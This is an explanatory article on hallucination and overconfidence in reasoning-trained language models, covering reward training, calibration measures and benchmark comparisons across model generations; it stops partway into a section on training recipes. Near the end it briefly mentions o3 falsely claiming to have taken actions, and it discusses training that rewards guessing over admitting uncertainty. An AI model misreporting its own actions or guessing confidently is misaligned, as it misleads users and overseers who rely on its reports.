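# Overconfidence and hallucination in reasoning-trained language models

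## What do hallucination, calibration and reasoning training mean?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate text in which it works through a problem, before it gives a final answer. Well-known early examples are OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. These models do much better than their predecessors at mathematics, science and programming. Like other language models, they also hallucinate, meaning they present plausible falsehoods as fact. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training makes hallucination rarer or more common.

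Any system that answers hard questions will sometimes be wrong, and a wrong answer does less harm when it comes with a warning that it may be wrong. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. A model could become more accurate and more overconfident at the same time, and the published figures for both depend a good deal on how researchers define the terms.

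### How developers make a reasoning model

Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) emphasizes that nothing in this text marks statements as true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. In the research paper behind the post, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this lack of pattern to derive a lower bound on hallucination. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays, even before any reasoning training.

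The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model to imitate example responses, in this case long worked solutions. DeepSeek collected thousands of these for DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). When the solutions come from a stronger model, this is called distillation, and DeepSeek made several smaller reasoning models that way.

The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open training recipes, introduced. Older chatbot training used a reward model, a separate neural network that scores responses according to human preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that checks the final answer. The program gives a fixed reward, usually 1, if the answer is verifiably correct, and 0 otherwise.

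DeepSeek published enough of its settings to follow a single question through the process. Suppose the question asks how many positive divisors 360 has, and the stored answer is 24. The current model writes sixteen separate responses, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the responses differ. Say that four end in 24 and twelve in some other number. A program picks the final answer out of each response, from a box or some other agreed place, and compares it with 24. The four matching responses earn 1 and the other twelve earn 0. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then turns each reward $r_i$ into an "advantage", which measures how well that response did against its fifteen siblings:

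$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of the four correct responses more likely and those of the twelve wrong ones less likely. GRPO also clips the size of any single change and adds a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek used 32 questions in each step, with 16 responses per question, for a total of 512 responses.

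The reward is an outcome reward, meaning it depends only on the final answer. A response that reaches 24 through two mistakes that cancel out therefore gets the same +1.73 as a sound derivation. If all sixteen responses are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. A response that ends in "I don't know" gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong number. The leading explanation of why such training might encourage guessing starts from this fact.

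DeepSeek first tried this method on its own. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no worked solutions to imitate. The only addition was an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning inside the right tags. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained DeepSeek-R1 with SFT on worked solutions, then reinforcement learning, then another round of SFT that included ordinary writing and question answering, and finally more reinforcement learning. This last stage used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness alongside the checking program.

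*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this pipeline as the de facto reference implementation, and *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls SFT followed by reinforcement learning the dominant recipe. Commercial developers disclose much less. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the company uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to think before they answer, and it mentions a few specific rewards, including one for honestly admitting that a task cannot be completed. So a product labelled a "reasoning model" has usually been through several kinds of training, and comparing two products cannot by itself show which kind of training changed the hallucination rate.

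### Hallucination and abstention

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Researchers often separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Kalai and colleagues give an example of each. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It also gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to reply only if it knew.

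Abstention is declining to give an answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or suggesting that the user look it up. Much of the literature blurs the line between abstention and hallucination, although that line is clear in principle. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty and four said their own paper had done so.

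Kim and colleagues' definition of hallucination and SimpleQA, a widely used test, treat hedged wrong answers differently. Under the definition, a model that replies "I am not sure, but maybe..." and then gets the fact wrong has not hallucinated, because it expressed uncertainty. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, built SimpleQA from 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single indisputable answer, and deliberately kept questions that at least one of four OpenAI models got wrong. A grading model sorts every response into correct, incorrect or not attempted, and an answer that contradicts the reference counts as incorrect "even if the contradiction is hedged". A model that learned to hedge its guesses but still gave them would therefore count as hallucinating less under Kim and colleagues' definition, without improving its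 SimpleQA results.

Kim and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of error by rewording a question without adding hints. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion, since the model evidently had access to the fact. If every version fails and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. A longer chain of thought could plausibly recover a fact that the model holds but has misapplied, but it seems less likely to supply one that the model lacks.

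### Reading a model's confidence

Abstention is a crude measure of confidence because a model either answers or declines to. Researchers measure confidence more precisely in three ways, which can give different results for the same answer.

Verbalized confidence is a probability or degree of certainty that the model states in words or numbers. Wei and colleagues asked for a best guess and a percentage confidence. Ordinary users can see this measure without access to the model's internals. But the model generates the number as text, and RLVR does not reward it for getting the number right.

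Answer probability is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its own answer. On a multiple-choice question, this can be the probability of a single letter, such as B. For longer answers, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) averaged the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. A reasoning model's chain of thought has usually settled on an answer before the model writes its final one, and the model is then nearly certain to repeat it. The probability of the answer given the chain can therefore be close to 1 even when the answer is false or the chain could easily have led to a different one.

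Measuring agreement across repeated samples avoids this problem by running the whole process many times. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and took the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence in it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses per question. For factual questions, they used another language model to group responses that meant the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. If 35 of the 50 responses fall into the largest group, confidence is 70%. The method takes a lot of computation, and it measures confidence in the most common answer, which may differ from the one a user would get by asking once.

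### Four measures, and what each one misses

Take $n$ answers, and let $q_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$ and $a_i$ the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy, when this is positive:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i$$

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but 79% of their answers were correct, an overconfidence of 9 points. That average combines errors in opposite directions, since the models were mostly underconfident on easy science questions and overconfident on hard logic puzzles.

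Expected calibration error (ECE) stops such errors from cancelling. One sorts the answers into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ with similar confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The absolute value removes the direction of the error, so Michael and colleagues report overconfidence separately. ECE also depends on how answers are grouped, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little. Some researchers divide the confidence scale into equal intervals, others put an equal number of answers into each group, and Michael and colleagues kept an extra group for answers with a confidence of exactly 1.

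The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (q_i - a_i)^2$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random correct answer got higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(q_{\text{right}} > q_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(q_{\text{right}} = q_{\text{wrong}})$$

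An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would make a well-calibrated model underconfident without changing its AUROC.

These measures can diverge widely, as an invented example shows. Two models answer the same ten questions, and both get the same seven right. Model A states 70% confidence in every answer. Model B states 95% confidence in six of its correct answers and 80% in the remaining correct answer and all three wrong ones.

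| | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

Model A's ten answers form one group with 70% confidence and 70% accuracy, so its ECE is a perfect 0. But its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check, because it is the same for the three wrong answers as for the seven right ones. Model B's answers form two groups. In the 95% group, all six are right, a gap of 0.05. In the 80% group, one of four is right, a gap of 0.55. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.25. Overconfidence is smaller, at 0.19, because the slight underconfidence in the 95% group offsets part of the overconfidence in the 80% group. To calculate AUROC, we pair each correct answer with each wrong one, which gives 21 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 18 pairs and ties in 3. Each tie counts as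 half, so the AUROC is 19.5/21, or 0.93.

Most people would prefer model B, whatever its ECE. A user who accepts only its 95% answers gets six out of six right and knows to look up the other four. Model B's fault is also easier to correct, since anyone who has measured it can learn to read "80%" as "25%". Similar relabelling would not help with model A. The Brier scores are almost equal because the measure combines the two qualities, as Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) note in the glossary of *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

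Real models can be both badly calibrated and unable to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Damani and colleagues trained a small model by RLVR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage, and then asked it to state its confidence. It got 63% of the answers right, with an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE and Brier score of 0.37 each. A model with that accuracy would get the same scores by stating 100% every time. The base model's AUROC was only slightly better, at 0.54. Answer probability, read from the same trained model, gave an ECE of 0.36 but an AUROC of 0.72, so the probabilities contained some information about which answers were doubtful that the stated confidence did not reflect.

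### What a hallucination rate divides by

A hallucination rate can be the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, or the share of only the questions it attempts. The two rates can differ widely when a model often abstains. OpenAI reported SimpleQA results for two of its 2025 reasoning models, both without web access. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%, so it was wrong on about 76% of the questions it attempted. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%, so it was wrong on about 54% of the questions it attempted.

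| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 75% | 26% |
| questions the model attempted | about 76% | about 54% |
| questions the model did not answer correctly | about 99% | about 33% |

OpenAI calculates the hallucination rate on SimpleQA as a share of all questions, including those the model doesn't answer. Although OpenAI describes SimpleQA as a measure of accuracy "for attempted answers", dividing by attempted answers alone would make accuracy and hallucination rate add up to 100%, and for gpt-5-thinking-mini they add up to 48%. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses the same method and gives o4-mini a hallucination rate of 0.750. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking-mini hallucinates about a third as often as o4-mini.

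Dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of attempted questions gives the chance that an answer a user receives is wrong. The improvement is much smaller on this measure, and gpt-5-thinking-mini is still wrong on more than half of these questions that it attempts. Wei and colleagues instead report the share of attempted questions answered correctly, which they call "correct given attempted".

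Dividing a model's wrong answers by all the questions it failed to answer correctly shows how it behaves when it lacks the right answer. In those cases, o4-mini gave a wrong answer almost every time, and gpt-5-thinking-mini did so one time in three. Of the three rates, this one best isolates a habit of guessing. It can mislead on its own, because a model that knew 95% of the answers and guessed at the rest would have a rate of 100%, the worst possible, while a model that knew far less but usually abstained would have a low rate.

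Their similar shares of correct answers suggest that the two models have similar knowledge, and nearly all the difference in their results comes from when they abstain. The newer model seems to abstain mostly on questions it would have gotten wrong. It abstained on more than half of the questions and still got 22% right, whereas o4-mini's correct answers would have fallen from 24% to about 12% if it had withheld half of its answers at random. Both are reasoning models from the same company, so reasoning training does not determine how often a model guesses, whatever its effect on factual reliability.

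A long response may contain dozens of claims, so errors can be counted per claim or per response. The *GPT-5 System Card* also uses "hallucination rate" for the percentage of factual claims that contain an error. On prompts representative of real ChatGPT use, this rate was 26% lower for gpt-5-main, the version that answers without extended thinking, than for its predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI also found that gpt-5-main gave 44% fewer responses with at least one major factual error. Neither percentage can be compared with a SimpleQA score.

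### Calibration before reasoning models

In theory, base models should be fairly well calibrated, because pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that actually comes next. Suppose that when 70% of a model's samples agree on an answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its penalty by moving some probability away from its favoured answers, and Nakkiran and colleagues argue that long pretraining should make such easy improvements. This argument applies only if training uses this kind of penalty, which RLVR does not, and if the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts to write, which a long chain of thought makes difficult. Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement across samples from base models that answered directly, and found nearly all of the models well calibrated, including some with under a billion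 parameters.

Early results fit this picture. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, found that large pretrained models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and that calibration improved with size. Models that had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the preference-based training used for chatbots, looked badly miscalibrated. A single adjustment to the temperature, which spreads the probabilities more evenly over the options, largely fixed this on three tests, though the researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that such an adjustment couldn't fix. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the same pattern in a much stronger model. The pretrained GPT-4 was highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and further training significantly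 reduced its calibration. These results predate RLVR as a standard method, and both teams measured confidence by the probability the model gave to an answer option, without a long chain of thought before the answer.

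## Have reasoning models hallucinated more than their predecessors?

Some have, and the best-known case is OpenAI's o3, released on April 16, 2025, together with a smaller reasoning model, o4-mini. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) compares both with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on PersonQA, OpenAI's in-house set of questions about people. o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1, and o4-mini three times as often.

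OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result to its size, since smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. Size doesn't explain the result for o3, which gave both more correct and more incorrect answers than o1. OpenAI said that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and therefore makes more accurate and more inaccurate ones, but that more research was needed to understand the cause.

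The published numbers fit this account. If OpenAI calculated its PersonQA rates as shares of all questions, as it does for SimpleQA, then the questions a model got neither right nor wrong are the ones it declined to answer, and the last three rows of this table can be calculated from the first two.

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy) | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong (hallucination rate) | 16% | 33% | 48% |
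| Declined | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 30% | 80% | 75% |

The biggest change from o1 to o3 was that o3 almost stopped abstaining. Out of every hundred questions, it attempted 29 more than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. The success rate on the additional attempts was about 41%, compared with 75% on the questions o1 chose to answer. This is consistent with o3 guessing at questions that o1 would have skipped, although the totals can't show which questions the two models handled differently. Of the answers o3 gave, 36% were wrong, up from 25% for o1, so its answers became less reliable, but by less than the doubled hallucination rate suggests.

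OpenAI described the same effect as minor on SimpleQA, the public test of short factual questions, where o1 got 47% right and 44% wrong, and o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong. But o1 abstained on only about 9% of the questions and o3 on none, so o3 attempted about nine more per hundred and got only two more right. The effect looks small mainly because o1 was already guessing at most of the questions it couldn't answer.

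PersonQA is limited evidence because OpenAI has not published the questions, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test, and the system card gives neither the number of questions nor a margin of error. OpenAI's figures for the same model also change. In April 2025 it reported that o3 was wrong on 51% of SimpleQA questions. The GPT-5 system card that August put the figure at 46%, with a general caution that comparison values come from the latest versions of live models and may differ from those published at launch. That five-point change is nearly as large as the seven-point gap between o1 and o3 on the same test.

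A more basic problem is that all three models in the comparison are reasoning models. OpenAI trained all of them, including o1, which had the lowest hallucination rate, by large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. The PersonQA results therefore show that one reasoning model can hallucinate much more than another, but they cannot show that reasoning models hallucinate more than conventional ones.

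Comparisons of o3 with conventional models give mixed results. In OpenAI's August 2025 figures for SimpleQA without web access, o3 got 54% of questions right and 46% wrong, while the conventional model GPT-4o got 44% right and 52% wrong. But o3 did worse than GPT-4o on a Chinese-language test of factual hallucination, which contradicts reality. In *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, a University of Hong Kong team led by Jack Jiang evaluated 37 models on this and on what it called faithful hallucination, which departs from the context. Higher scores are better. On the factual scale, o3 scored 49 and o4-mini 44, compared with 53 for GPT-4o and 59 for GPT-4.1, another conventional OpenAI model.

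### What happened after o3

OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking in August 2025 as the successor to o3. It tested both models with web browsing enabled on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and found that the share of factual claims containing an error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. The new model also gave 78% fewer responses with at least one major error. On both measures, gpt-5-main, the version without extended thinking, improved less over GPT-4o.

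A language model with web access did the grading. People who independently assessed the claims it had extracted agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI then reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader had usually found a real error that the people had missed. This is somewhat reassuring, but it relies on the company's own reading of the disputed cases.

OpenAI also tested the models on open-ended prompts from two public benchmarks. The LongFact prompts are for detailed responses about particular people, places and concepts, and the FActScore prompts are for biographies. The grader, o3 itself, listed the factual claims in each response, then looked them up in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. By this count, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without browsing.

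The improvement on SimpleQA was much smaller. gpt-5-thinking got 55% of the questions right and 40% wrong, which OpenAI called a slight improvement in hallucination rate over o3. It abstained on only about 5%, so when it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer almost nine times in ten. OpenAI did not report a gpt-5-thinking result for PersonQA, the test where o3 had looked worst. The Hong Kong team's independent scores do support the claim of progress. GPT-5 in its thinking mode scored 72 on the factual scale, compared with 49 for o3.

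To reduce hallucination in GPT-5, OpenAI trained the models to browse effectively and to make fewer errors when relying on their own knowledge. It focused on complex, open-ended factual prompts, which also showed the largest measured gains. Developers can therefore greatly reduce a reasoning model's error rate while still training it by reinforcement learning. The results do not show whether reasoning training was still raising the rate, with the factuality training more than offsetting the increase.

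By September 2026, OpenAI was using a different test, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, then measured how often a new response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings. OpenAI warned that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use.

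Choosing prompts in this way also favours a newer model. Suppose that two models each make errors on 10% of prompts, but on unrelated ones. If a tester runs both models on only the prompts where the older one failed, the older model will fail on nearly all of them and the newer one on about 10%, even though the two are equally reliable. The real distortion must be far smaller, because OpenAI's set draws on several earlier models and a model's answers vary between attempts, but it is in the same direction as the improvement that OpenAI reported.

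OpenAI changed the hallucination rates in Astra's launch announcement twice within two days. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. Early copies from September 3 gave a rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which made Astra's rate about a third of Sol's. A copy from later that afternoon gave 2% and 9.4%, or about a fifth. OpenAI had restored the original figures by the time Forlini's article appeared the next day.

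OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate. Noise of that size matters little for a mathematics score of 80%, but it can be as large as a hallucination rate of 4%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. Astra beat its predecessor in every version of the figures, so it seems more certain that Astra improved than by how much.

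### AA-Omniscience, an independent test

A weakness of all OpenAI's comparisons is that the company chose the tests and ran them on its own products. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models from many developers, introduced an alternative in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A language-model agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources.

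The benchmark reports three numbers. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, which include those it declined or answered only partially. The index combines knowledge and restraint by adding a point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer:

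$$\text{Index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

A model loses no points for abstaining, so answering raises its expected score only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. A model that answered every question and got 45% right would score −10, but it would score 45 if it abstained on the questions it got wrong.

In Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), only three models had more right answers than wrong ones, and the best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, had an index of just 4.8. The most accurate models, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not have the lowest hallucination rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest, which the announcement gives as 28% in one place and 26% in another, and the rates for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released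 in 2024 without reasoning training, had a rate of 51%. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading reasoning models, were more inclined to guess than the older model, although they also knew more.

A very high hallucination rate on this benchmark doesn't mean that most of a model's answers are wrong. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, had the best accuracy yet recorded, at 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that it didn't get right:

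$$(1 - 0.57) \times 0.86 \approx 0.37$$

GPT-5.5 was therefore wrong on about 37% of all questions and gave a partial answer or none on the remaining 6%. Subtracting the 37% it got wrong from the 57% it got right gives an index of 20, which matches the score listed at the time on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page.

We can reconstruct other models' results from the same relationship. If $I$ is the index divided by 100 and $h$ is the hallucination rate, accuracy is $(I + h)/(1 + h)$. For the two models that ranked above GPT-5.5 that month, this formula gives approximate figures for the columns that Artificial Analysis didn't state in its announcement.

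| April 2026 | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | about 55% | about 22% | about 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | about 46% | about 20% | about 35% | 36% | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | about 37% | about 6% | 86% | 20 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 are all reasoning models. Gemini answered almost as many questions correctly as GPT-5.5 and gave far fewer wrong answers, because it declined to answer more of the questions it would have gotten wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 14 points higher on the index than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but Artificial Analysis attributed most of the gain to knowledge, with only a modest improvement in hallucination. A developer can thus make each new model more reliable on average by adding knowledge while barely changing its tendency to guess.

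A low hallucination rate isn't enough to make a model useful. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis had recorded was 1%, for a non-reasoning version of MiniCPM5-1B. This model is tiny by current standards, and its rate was low because it almost never gave an answer when it didn't have the right one. In April, the lowest rates had been 17% and 22%, both for reasoning versions of Grok 4.20.

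Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. The new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy to separate the leading models, and most models score lower on it for that reason alone. Figures from the two versions therefore don't form a trend. Even figures from the original version may not be strictly comparable with each other, since Artificial Analysis (2026) announced an upgrade to the grading models in August in *Launching v4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

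On the new version, as of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Carbon also had the highest net score (the new name for the index), at 54. Carbon's two figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong, and declined to answer most of the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22% of the questions, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Argon was more cautious than either, but it isn't among the top three on net score, so it can't have got much more than 48% of the questions right.

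The same firm tested these current reasoning models on the same questions, and their tendency to guess varied more than tenfold, so developers seem to have a good deal of control over it. Memorisation of the published sample of questions does not appear to explain the scores. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions and found an average difference of 0.2 points.

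### Long answers with citations

A model can easily abstain on a short factual question by replying that it doesn't know, but people more often ask for explanations and then ask follow-up questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in such conversations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, for three turns in total. The instructions tell the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims in every turn.

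A judging system then splits the answers into individual claims, searches for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. It marks a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim, so a true statement with the wrong citation fails. For programming, where citations are rare, the system looks for invented packages, functions and arguments, and a single one fails the whole response.

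To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three fields that require citations and sampled up to five claims per response. That gave at most 1,500 claims per model in each field. They used all 200 programming questions.

Every model hallucinated often. Without web search, the average hallucination rate was 54% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on, 60% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 62% for Gemini 3 Pro. Web search reduced the rate to 38% for GPT-5.2 and 30% for Opus 4.5, the lowest of any model tested. The models were current when the paper came out in February 2026, but developers have since released several newer generations.

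Web search mostly eliminated invented sources. On the research questions, it reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28% to 6%, but the share not supported by the cited source fell only from 74% to 52%. A model can find the right paper and still misreport its contents, and Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they retrieved. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer also reappeared later in the conversation.

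These rates aren't comparable with those from PersonQA or AA-Omniscience, because the questions were deliberately chosen to require niche information and the requirement to cite sources adds a second way to fail. Two postgraduate students annotated more than 120 claims from ten responses, and the judge agreed with their consensus on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5%. Small differences between models could easily reflect the judge's mistakes.

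### The same model with reasoning on and off

Many developers now let users switch extended reasoning off, so a model can be compared with and without it, which is a cleaner comparison than one between successive products. Fan and colleagues tested three such pairs. *HalluWorld* (2026), a controlled benchmark that checks a model's output against an explicit reference world, adds two more. Its hard subset contains the twelve combinations of level and text format on which at least five models had a hallucination rate of 20% or more. The Hong Kong team tested two further pairs.

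| Test | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluHard, hallucination rate | GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 53.8% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8% | 76.8% |
| HalluWorld hard subset, hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.5% | 17.8% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.0% | 17.9% |
| Hong Kong factual score (higher is better) | Claude 4 Opus | 64 | 73 |
| | Doubao 1.5 Pro | 57 | 60 |

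Results were better with reasoning in six of the seven pairs, and DeepSeek's one-point decline is too small to mean much. Most of the gains are modest, and the averages include some declines. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on medical guidelines, at 74.0% with reasoning and 72.7% without it, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did clearly worse on programming, at 74.6% with reasoning and 67.8% without it. On the Hong Kong team's other scale, which measures departures from the context, both models lost four points when they reasoned. The scores listed for the leading models on that scale are all multiples of four, which would fit a 25-item test, so each loss may reflect a single item.

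Despite its reputation for hallucinating, o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate of any model on HalluWorld's hard subset, 15.5%, ahead of GPT-5.5 and both Claude models. This may be because a model can work out whether statements about a small world described in its prompt are true, but can't deduce the facts of a stranger's biography. If so, a model could easily be among the best on one kind of test and poor on another.

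OpenAI remarked that o3 makes more claims, and Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-5.2. On the legal questions, it cited 647 different sources with reasoning off and 920 at the highest reasoning setting, and the judge could extract more claims from the model's longer answers. Yet its hallucination rate fell from 46% to 26%, though not steadily, with 29% at the low setting and 34% at the medium one. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44% and 47% at every setting tested. The judge sampled at most five claims per response, so the rate describes the average claim, and a longer answer with a lower rate can still contain as many false statements as a shorter one.

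In a separate experiment with 350 short questions about obscure or invented facts, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with reasoning on than with it off, while DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the opposite trend. Fan and colleagues suggest that more effective thinking makes a model better at detecting the limits of its knowledge, but two model families are not enough to test this hypothesis.

The table shows fairly directly what happens when a user turns reasoning on. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of reasoning training, because switching reasoning off doesn't undo the training. If reinforcement learning had taught a model to guess, the model might guess in both modes, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem.

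Comparing successive products has the opposite problem, since nearly everything changes at once. Between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI added training aimed at factual errors. o4-mini differs from o1 in size. Companies may also change what a model learned in pretraining, or how readily it abstains, without disclosing it. Most of these tests also count only factual errors, so they leave out a model's false claims to have taken actions. o3 became known for such claims, which the research lab Transluce documented.

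The low hallucination rates of the Gemini 4 models confirm that a reasoning model need not guess whenever it lacks an answer, as gpt-5-thinking-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA had already suggested. The rise in hallucination rate from o1 to o3 is evidence that a developer can extend reasoning training, improve a model's accuracy and end up with one that abstains far less. This comparison doesn't show whether the reinforcement learning was responsible. To find out, researchers need to train copies of a single base model in different ways and give them all the same questions.

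## Does the training recipe decide whether factual accuracy rises or falls?

The main evidence that the training recipe decides whether factual accuracy rises or falls comes from Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* They wanted to explain why DeepSeek reported better SimpleQA results for its reasoning model R1 while OpenAI reported more hallucination for o3 than for o1. Because they couldn't afford to train large models, they took twelve published reasoning models, paired each with a non-reasoning counterpart, and grouped the pairs by how the developer had trained the reasoning model.

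One group of models had the full recipe, SFT (often called a cold start) followed by RLVR. A second group had only RLVR, like DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The rest had only SFT, mostly through distillation.

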